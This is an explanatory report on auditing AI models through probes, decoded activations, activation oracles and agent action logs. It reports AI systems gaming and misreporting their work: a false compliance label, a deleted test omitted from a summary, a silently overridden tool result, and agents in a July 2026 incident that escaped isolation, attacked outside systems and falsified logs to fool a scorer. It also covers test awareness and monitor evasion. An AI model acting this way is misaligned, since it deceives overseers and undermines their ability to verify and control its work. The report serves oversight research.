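| A classifier that sees only the text | A property that anyone could recognise from the wording | Whether the model uses the property |
| Testing on new structures, sources or models | A rule that works only for examples like those in training | A misleading cue that all the examples share |
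| Intervention on the activations | Whether a change in the internal state affects the output | Information that the model uses in a form the intervention leaves alone |

These controls have changed conclusions before. A text-only classifier beat the probe in Villuri and colleagues' free-answer test, and Laubrock's probe for AI-written news failed on chat messages.

### Readable hazards that steering did not correct

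Basu and colleagues also tried to use the information in the activations to improve answers. They used Qwen and a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can switch on or off. The table shows how many missed hazards each intervention corrected and how many correct detections it lost.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
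|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switching off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switching off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: setting 20 hazard-related sparse-autoencoder features to typical values for detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shifting the activation at layer 22 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
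| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the strongest steering produced a clear net improvement, and it left three quarters of the errors uncorrected. At strength 1, a random direction corrected 7 of the missed hazards, slightly more than the chosen direction. In Steerling, the hazard concepts worked no better than random ones. These counts cover only the hazardous cases, so they don't show whether the strong steering also caused more false alarms.

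The experiments by Basu and colleagues support a narrower conclusion than the one they suggest, that steering a model while it runs has fundamental limits. They steered the activations along the average difference between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, rather than along the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.50. They also steered only at the last token, whereas the probe used an average over the whole input.

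The sparse autoencoder was also a weak tool, so its failure is little evidence about what a better one could do. The researchers trained it on 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, far more than the few that should be.

The study shows that an accurate probe doesn't by itself provide a way to correct the model. An operator could still use the probe as an alarm alongside the model, without changing any activations. The alarm could work whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects, but the probe would have to work on messages from new sources.

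### Whether a model's own activations predict its errors best

A probe that predicts a model's mistakes from its activations may be measuring only how hard the questions are. To test for this, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted each model's errors from another model's activations as well as from its own. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and recorded the activations at the last token of a question, before any answer. For example, one probe used Llama's activations to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, and another used Gemma's. They also included an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for purposes such as search.

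On the complete test sets, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage. When the comparison included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, Gemma's own activations scored about 0.02 higher in AUC than the best outside activations on three sets of factual questions. For the other three models, the best outside activations did as well or slightly better. On mathematics problems, no model's own activations had an advantage.

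Ashuach and colleagues point out that the models tend to fail on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematics problems. Activations that predict Gemma will fail therefore also tend to predict that Llama will. To remove this effect, the researchers trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

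On these questions, each model's own activations predicted its factual errors better than the other models' activations did. With Qwen3-32B included, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 AUC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and it was less consistent on the third factual set, Mintaka. It appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which would fit a signal from recalling a fact. In mathematics there was again no consistent advantage, possibly because a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can detect.

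The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5 per cent, meaning the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share closed = (AUC from own activations − best AUC from other activations) / (1 − best AUC from other activations)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, a lead of 0.034 closed 6.8 per cent of this distance, so the best outside AUC must have been about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation for all four models on both datasets puts the AUC from a model's own activations between about 0.49 and 0.57. These are averages over layers, and the lead reached 0.08 at the best layer. Even so, the signal specific to each model is very weak on the questions that can isolate it.

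The selection of questions also puts the other model at a disadvantage. If its activations contain a signal about its own success, that signal points the wrong way on all of these questions. This could explain part of the lead, though it would still mean that some model has a signal about itself. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the names and nouns in a question, without its grammar, account for a substantial part of the predictions on factual questions. A probe for errors can help someone decide which answers to check, but most of what it measures is probably not private to the model.

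### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A probe needs labelled examples, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has none. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, need none, because their standard of success is how well one model can rebuild an activation from another model's description. Both models start as copies of the model under study. The describer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token, and writes a description z. The rebuilder computes an activation ĥ(z) from z alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two activations:

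L = E ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller distance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues express the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A rebuilder that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

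A description can score highly and still omit important information. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance, so a description could in principle explain 80 per cent and leave out everything the model can report.

The formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this partly by first training the describer on readable summaries. They then checked for a hidden code by rewording the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

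The preparatory summaries may have biased the describer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from the text alone, following instructions to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The describer therefore first learned to talk about a model's thoughts by imitating another model's guesses. This preparation alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary text instead of assistant conversations.

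### False details and ways to check them

The descriptions make false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. For example, a description of the rhyme about the rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic notes was nowhere in the prompt. A reader can catch such errors by comparing the description with the text the model received. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these false claims to find out which parts of a description deserve more trust.

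Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, a description named a particular historical source that the text did not mention. Like most of the false claims, this one was related to the text's subject.

The researchers compared the description at the last token of a text with those at the nine tokens before it, and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. The researchers also deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge any single claim.

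These checks cover only claims about the input text. Claims about what the model is thinking may follow the same pattern, but nobody can check them against the text. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the descriptions, it was trying to mislead a grader, but the transcript confirms only that it used the macro and set the variable.

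Because a text decoder's descriptions can be wrong, the researchers look for independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer in the original language. Other methods also supported the descriptions in a case where Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result.

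Another test is to edit a description and convert it back into an activation. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited activations. It gave odd numbers more often than after random steering. This is better evidence than the steered rhyme about a mouse, because neither "reward" nor "penalty" is part of the answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

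### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

The method is most prominently used to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness was one cause of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in the blackmail scenario. In a similar test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and did not mention any suspicion, but the method produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

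Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and obtained a description for each token. A language model graded whether each description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the language model's 97 per cent of the time. A transcript counted as showing awareness of being tested if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test.

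This rule is sensitive to rare errors. If a share f of descriptions mentions a test by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of transcripts with a false flag is

1 − (1 − f)^50

so an error in one description out of 1,000 would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The rule can also miss awareness that appears only briefly. If it appeared at 20 tokens in a response of 4,000, a sample of 50 would include one of them only about 22 per cent of the time.

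Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers made three changes that should affect its belief and checked whether the measure moved as expected.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4 per cent as an approximate noise level. The flagged share exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic reports 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent for the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations on claude.ai.

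Researchers also steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations in this experiment, the measure rose when they steered towards the direction and fell when they steered away from it, even where the model's text showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested.

In a final test, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

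Each result has an alternative explanation. Tests differ from ordinary conversations in format and subject, and the grader counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model could recognise the format of a familiar benchmark without concluding that anyone is evaluating it. Rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as any belief, so a describer that picked up the style of the text would produce the same result. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but the researchers made the direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. Adding the direction therefore shows mainly that the describer can detect this idea when it is present. The fall after subtracting the direction is more informative because it suggests that the idea was already partly present.

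The three experiments make it likely that the measure responds to something about being tested, but they don't show that it measures how strongly the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged, and descriptions at tokens right next to such a remark also failed to mention it. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. The signs of test recognition found with the J-lens in Sonnet 4.5 give some independent support for the measure's link to being tested.

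### Answers that come from the decoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer their method to asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, because the model could draw new conclusions from the whole conversation when it answers, while the describer receives only one activation. But they accept that the describer could still infer things that the activation does not encode.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this in two earlier kinds of decoder. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training. LIT trains a decoder to answer questions about activations. A typical task is to name the currency of a country that the target model has just read about. For comparison, they gave the same questions to a model that saw the original text but no activations.

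| Method | Correct, Llama 3.1 8B | Correct, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave the decoders no overall advantage. A decoder could detect "United States" in the activation and supply "dollar" from its own training, so a correct answer would not show that the target model had represented the currency. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. A second model, given only the reconstruction, did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks.

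The researchers then taught a target model facts about invented people that the decoder had not learned. When the facts followed stereotypes about names, LIT identified the country of origin 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent, and the decoders' answers fitted the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. With completely fictional names and attributes, both methods scored zero.

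The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activations may have contained little about these facts. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time. The shuffled facts are stronger evidence, because the decoders gave answers that matched what they had already learned. Li and colleagues studied models with about 8 billion parameters and did not test natural language autoencoders, which are given no question that could hint at what to say.

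A similar doubt applies to one of the autoencoders' successes. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent with a natural language autoencoder discovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of its attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools. But the describer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, whose training documents described those biases, so its descriptions may have drawn partly on that training rather than on the activation. This matters little if an auditor only wants to find a hidden motive, but it makes a description less reliable as a record of one activation.

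A game with secret words gives clearer evidence that decoders can read activations. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced activation oracles, taught each target model one of 20 words, which it may hint at but must never name. The decoder receives activations from the end of the user's message, which does not contain the word, before the target has written any hint. Without the activations, no method could be right more than one time in 20. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, which named the word in 22 to 43 per cent of cases.

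### A concept the oracle learned not to mention

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that training an oracle on activations from the model it will later read made it worse at recovering the secret itself. The study compared three kinds of oracle on models that hid words such as "leaf" or "moon". The first was trained on activations from the original model, the second on activations from a model with a different secret, and the third on activations from a model with the same secret. The table shows how often each kind recovered the word from models whose only special training was to give helpful clues.

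| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

With models trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a model that hid "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a model that hid "moon" did the reverse. A probe could still recover the missing word from the oracle's own activations far better than chance, so the information had reached the oracle but was lost before it answered. Removing the oracle's learned changes in layers 18 to 23 restored much of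 the word's probability.

The oracle likely learned to ignore the secret because it was present in the activations throughout training, whatever the question. The same could happen to a natural language autoencoder. If a trait adds the same vector to every activation, the rebuilder can add that vector each time, and the describer can leave the trait out without making the reconstruction worse. FVE also ignores this constant part, because it measures distances from the average. The auditing test on Claude Haiku 3.5 is somewhat reassuring, because the autoencoder did mention a motive that the model had learned. However, autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea of exploiting reward models.

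### How much confidence an oracle's answer deserves

An oracle's answers sound just as fluent when they are wrong. An oracle built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did. Rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10 percentage points. Jakkli and colleagues, cited by Torrielli and colleagues, tried existing oracles on safety tasks and found about half of the free-form answers too vague to check.

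Torrielli and colleagues used the secret-word game to find out whether an oracle's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They compared several measures, including these:

- the number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is;
- how often its most common answer occurs among 20 sampled answers to the same question;
- the probability of its chosen word when it must pick from the list of 20 candidates.

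| Oracle for | Correct, free answer | Correct, from the list | AUC, written number | AUC, agreement | AUC, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The written confidence number was useless, and on Qwen3.6-27B it tended to be higher for wrong answers. When the secret was "blue", that oracle wrote 100 per cent for both a right answer and a wrong one, although agreement among samples was 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one. An oracle's probabilities can still be informative when its written number is not. When the researchers made the oracles choose between five labels from "very low" to "very high" and used the probabilities of the labels, they got a useful signal on all four oracles.

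The list helps because nearly all the wrong open-ended answers named none of the 20 candidates. The oracles often answered "secret" or "password", repeating a word from the question. They picked the right word in a third to a half of those cases when restricted to the list.

Agreement among repeated answers can also serve as a probability if the randomness of the sampling is adjusted, and cases with five known secret words were enough to do this. But agreement only measures how consistent the decoder is. A decoder that follows a stereotype, like those of Li and colleagues, could give the same wrong answer 20 times. In the secret-word game, cases with known answers reveal such errors. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no known answers or list of candidates, so Torrielli and colleagues suggest using agreement or the answer's own probability only to decide which descriptions to check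 by hand first.

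## What logs show when an agent's account is wrong

An auditor can check a decoded description, or an agent's own account of its work, against a log of what the agent did. An agent usually ends a task with a summary, which the model writes like any other text, whereas the software that runs the tools normally writes the log. A log entry needs much less interpretation than a probe score or a decoded description, but the log covers only the events that someone arranged to record.

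### What a trace contains

OpenTelemetry, the project behind the draft standard for tool logs, divides an agent's activity into spans. Each span records one operation, with its name, start time and end time. Every span includes the identifier of the trace it belongs to, and every span except the first also includes the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild a whole task as a tree.

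OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span named invoke_agent for an agent's whole run. Its child spans are a chat span for each call to the model and an execute_tool span for each tool call. In the invented trace below, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a calendar program and run the tests. The agent's final message is "I fixed the bug, and all the tests pass."

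| Span | Seconds from start | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent | 0.0 to 43.9 | Agent's name, conversation identifier |
| chat | 0.1 to 6.3 | Model's name, 1,900 tokens in, 210 out |
| execute_tool (edit_file) | 6.4 to 6.5 | Call identifier, no error |
| chat | 6.6 to 10.4 | Model's name, 2,200 tokens in, 40 out |
| execute_tool (run_tests) | 10.5 to 40.5 | Call identifier, error type "timeout" |
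| chat | 40.6 to 43.9 | Model's name, 2,300 tokens in, 60 out, finish reason "stop" |

The only test run timed out after 30 seconds, so the agent had no basis for saying that the tests passed. An operator can notice this only by comparing the trace with the final message, which the default record doesn't include.

If the tests in the example had run to the end and three had failed, the trace could look much like that of a successful run. The tool itself would have worked, so the software might record no error, and the failures would appear only in the tool's result, which is also missing from the trace by default. Timings can sometimes help when no error is recorded. If a set of tests normally takes ten minutes, it can hardly have run in full during a call that lasted 0.2 seconds.

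Developers can choose to record the contents. The conventions include an example in which an agent looks up the weather in Paris. The model's request and the tool's response ("rainy, 57°F") have the same call identifier, so a reader can match them and check whether the agent's reply gives the same weather. For production systems that handle large amounts of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the contents separately, with their own access controls, and keeping only references in the trace.

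The log format is still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August. Logs from two products that follow the conventions may therefore differ in field names and what they cover.

### A wrong result that the model did not mention

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one example in detail. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons,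 but also required it to report results accurately.

A complete log shows that the tool returned 492 and the reply gave 491. The user received the right number but couldn't know that the tool had returned a different one. A default OpenTelemetry trace would not show the discrepancy, because a developer has to turn on the fields that record the two numbers, and the tool call ended without an error.

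The log fits several explanations. The model could have detected the error and recalculated, miscopied the result and been right by luck, or arrived at 491 before calling the tool. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of the tool's result. This was a hypothesis about the mechanism, and the method that produced it often gets details wrong.

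Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the decoder's account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. The estimates come from gradients, which measure how much the output would change after a very small change in an internal quantity. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem. The model's answer drew on both this feature and one for "ends in 92" at the tool's output, but the "91" feature had more influence. The graph therefore supports the decoder's account, but also suggests that the tool's result had some effect. Because this is a causal estimate for a single reply, based on small changes, removing the "91" feature and running the model again would be a more direct test.

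The descriptions also referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Because no such references appeared earlier, the researchers think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. This conclusion is less secure than the one about the precomputed answer, because a decoder can miss information in an activation, and the researchers used the attribution graph to test where the number came from, not whether there was a plan.

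The graph also doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the conflict. The statement that tool outputs were hidden from the user may have contributed. Gurnee and colleagues attributed the word "hiding" in their J-lens readings of a similar case to such a statement. Comparing the model's replies with and without the statement would show how much it matters.

### A false label and a deleted test

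An agent can put false statements in the records of its own work. For example, Claude Mythos Preview set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true in a script that did use macros. According to Anthropic, the variable was at the top of the script, and the task had prohibited macros, Python and scripts.

Nothing else in the script used this variable, so it could matter only to a person or program reading the code. The script alone is therefore good evidence that the variable was a false label. Decoded descriptions at those tokens also suggested an intention to deceive, with phrases such as "compliance marker" and "possibly to cheat detection". Anthropic describes the variable as an apparent attempt to fool automated checks, but did not test whether the model's unspoken reasoning about a grader affected what it wrote. An intention to deceive is therefore plausible, but less certain than the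 false label.

Whatever the intention, a check that searched the script for macros would have found them, while one that searched for a declaration of compliance would have accepted the script.

In another training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth, previously passing test, and the model deleted the file containing that test. It wrote in its reasoning that deleting a file does not count as modifying it, and that this file was outdated and no longer needed. It then reported that all five target tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

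Every statement in that report could be true, so checking each one against the log would not reveal the problem. The auditor has to look for events in the log that the report leaves out. The auditor again needs the contents of the tool calls, because a default trace would probably show only that a general command tool ran without an error.

The model's written reasoning gave an excuse for the deletion and never mentioned grading, but about 10 per cent of tokens had decoded descriptions that did, with phrases such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". A sparse-autoencoder feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. It trusts the descriptions because there were so many of them, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. However, the model had read in its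 instructions that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so it isn't surprising that it represented grading, and this doesn't show that grading was why it deleted the file.

### How often agents overstate their work

Anthropic calls the unspoken reasoning about graders rare but gives no rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers a broader problem, "overselling", in which agents create a false impression of success. It found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of sessions with coding agents. It also found that 1.9 per cent of sessions had severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission.

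These rates are low for a single session but would produce many incidents in a large company. They can't be used to rank models, because each model in the data worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. They also leave out milder overstatements. Monitor evasion could make false claims harder to measure, since an agent that weakens a review process also weakens a means of catching them.

Sometimes the agent's claim and the log agree but are both misleading. *ImpossibleBench* creates such cases on purpose by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. The agent's instructions are to follow the specification when the two conflict. A program that does so must fail these tests, so any pass means that the agent violated the specification. Such a run would look like a success in the log, and the agent's message that the tests passed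 would be accurate. Only someone who knew that the tests contradicted the specification could tell that the agent had ignored its instructions.

### What a log leaves out

A missing log entry is weaker evidence against an agent's account than an entry that contradicts it. Suppose an agent says it ran the tests, but the trace contains no such call. The agent may have invented the test run, or it may have used a tool that nobody had connected to the logging software. OpenTelemetry notes that an application's own code often runs the tools directly, and encourages developers to manually record calls that automatic logging does not cover. An auditor can conclude that the test run never happened only if the logging covers every way the agent could have run the tests.

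Systems may also keep only a sample of their traces, or shorten long messages before storing them. Some fields contain guesses. For example, the logging software records the model's provider using the best information it has, which can be wrong if requests pass through an intermediary.

Tasks that involve several agents add further gaps. *Instrumenting AI Agents*, a guide from the monitoring software company Honeycomb, describes a setup in which the agent that delegates a task records the handover, and the agent that receives it records its own model and tool calls. If only the delegating agent has logging, the trace shows the handover but not what the receiving agent did. Honeycomb groups a session's spans by conversation identifier, so work recorded without that identifier would be missing from the session's timeline.

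None of these fields contains the agent's reason for acting. A trace can show that an agent deleted a file after a test failed, and the order of events may suggest why. An auditor who wants more evidence of the reason needs the written reasoning, internal readings or new experiments, each with the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

The agent can introduce errors into the log. Usually, the software around the model writes the spans, and the model has no control over them. But many agents can run commands and edit files, and the agent writes some of the records investigators use, such as progress notes and descriptions of code changes. These are no more independent than its final summary. If the agent can also access the software that produces or stores the log, the other entries become less reliable too.

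### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

An investigation in summer 2026 faced nearly all of these problems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July, several of its models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and data. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods and findings.

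The investigators' main sources were a copy of an unsanctioned message board and about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and each transcript contained one agent's actions and raw written reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow how one agent's request led others to act. A default OpenTelemetry trace would have helped little with this, because it contains neither the messages nor the reasoning.

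The selection of transcripts also mattered. At first the investigators had only about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set could show how agents took part, but not how many used the message board without taking part. OpenAI later searched for agents that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. With the larger set, METR estimated that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

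The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed these and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. To find out how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked some of the agent's actions, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset, so the investigators could see only a little over 90 per cent of the activity. These figures are imprecise because the sample was small.

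In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, or roughly 90, the agent had falsified at least one entry to show a different command from the one it had run. The agents had a reason to tamper with the record because they believed the automatic scorer for their tasks would read the transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. As far as METR could tell, the scorer did not.

All the falsified entries that METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. More successful tampering might have left no trace, but METR would then have expected to find some cases of intermediate severity, and it found none. The message board is also a slightly uncertain source, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages significantly but can't rule it out.

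Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them, which is the same kind of false account the investigation was meant to uncover.

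The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious code change in inaccurate, innocuous terms, and the analysis agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the behaviour, suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning it was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. METR found no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but is not confident that METR would have noticed.

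The records supported a detailed account of what happened and some conclusions about why. METR judged from the messages and written reasoning that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. It is harder to establish why the models were disposed to cooperate in this way. One researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain it, but the investigation did not cover this.

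The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators would need to do to answer such questions: run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. The most thorough investigations would also remove parts of the training data to see how the resulting model behaved.

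## Who can see internal readings and what they can do with them

The investigators from METR and Redwood could read the agents' raw reasoning because OpenAI gave them the transcripts. A customer using OpenAI's recent models through its commercial service would normally have seen only summaries. Whether someone can notice a conflict between a reading and an output therefore depends partly on what the developer lets them see.

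### Access by role

Most of the experiments described so far used open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Anyone can download these models, run them and record every activation. With a closed model, normally only the developer can record activations. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, for example, describes how Anthropic read Claude Opus 4.6's activations during audits before its release. Other researchers could try the same method on open models, but they could not check the readings from Claude itself.

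| Observer | Weights and activations | Written reasoning | Log-probabilities | Action logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Raw text | Yes | Logs of its own systems |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Not specified publicly, but no model architecture | Not specified publicly | Not specified publicly | Internal tools, but no customer data |
| Business customer of a closed model | No | Usually a summary | A few per token, where the provider offers them | Logs of the agents it runs |
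| User of a closed chat product | No | Usually a summary, if anything | No | Whatever the product displays |
| EU authority | In limited cases, on request | Not named in the AI Act | Not named in the AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems, on request |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Yes | Raw text | Yes | Whatever they choose to record |

Developers give several reasons for withholding this material. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1, when it released the model in 2024, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the text. It did not want to train the reasoning to follow company policy, because that could make the reasoning less useful to monitors, or to show users the untrained text. The same concern about training applies to activations. If developers reward a model for readings that look good, training favours any change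 that improves the readings, including one that hides a problem from a probe without removing it.

Log-probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. The logits are z = W h, so complete lists of logits from many prompts vary in only about as many independent directions as h has entries. Someone who collected enough lists could work out the network's width. An API that returns only a few scores per token makes this harder, although Fedzechkina and colleagues could still recover details of an image from the top 20 scores.

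According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything it knows about the safety of its models because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Neither reason rules out showing users a few simple readings, which two Harvard researchers proposed in 2023.

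### A dashboard for chatbots

In *The System Model and the User Model* (2023), Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, while a chatbot shows its user only text. They proposed adding a display of the system's internal state. Their proposal assumes that neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world, an assumption they acknowledged was controversial.

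They thought two of these would be useful in almost any chatbot. The User Model is what the system represents about the person using it, such as their age or country. The System Model is what it represents about itself, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact.

Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate the User Model with ChatGPT conversations in Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to choose a gender when addressing someone. In one, ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user, even when she asked for help choosing clothes for a formal event. It switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg suspected that the system also assumes a user's gender in English, where the assumption could affect its advice without appearing in the wording.

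They called their argument tentative and untested. They had not run any user studies or found specific evidence of either model in a large system. Later research supplied some of that evidence, such as internal signs that an AI system recognises a test. But it also suggests that the two models may be hard to separate, since the same directions can encode the user's emotions and the assistant's. A gauge labelled as the system's fear might rise because the user is frightened.

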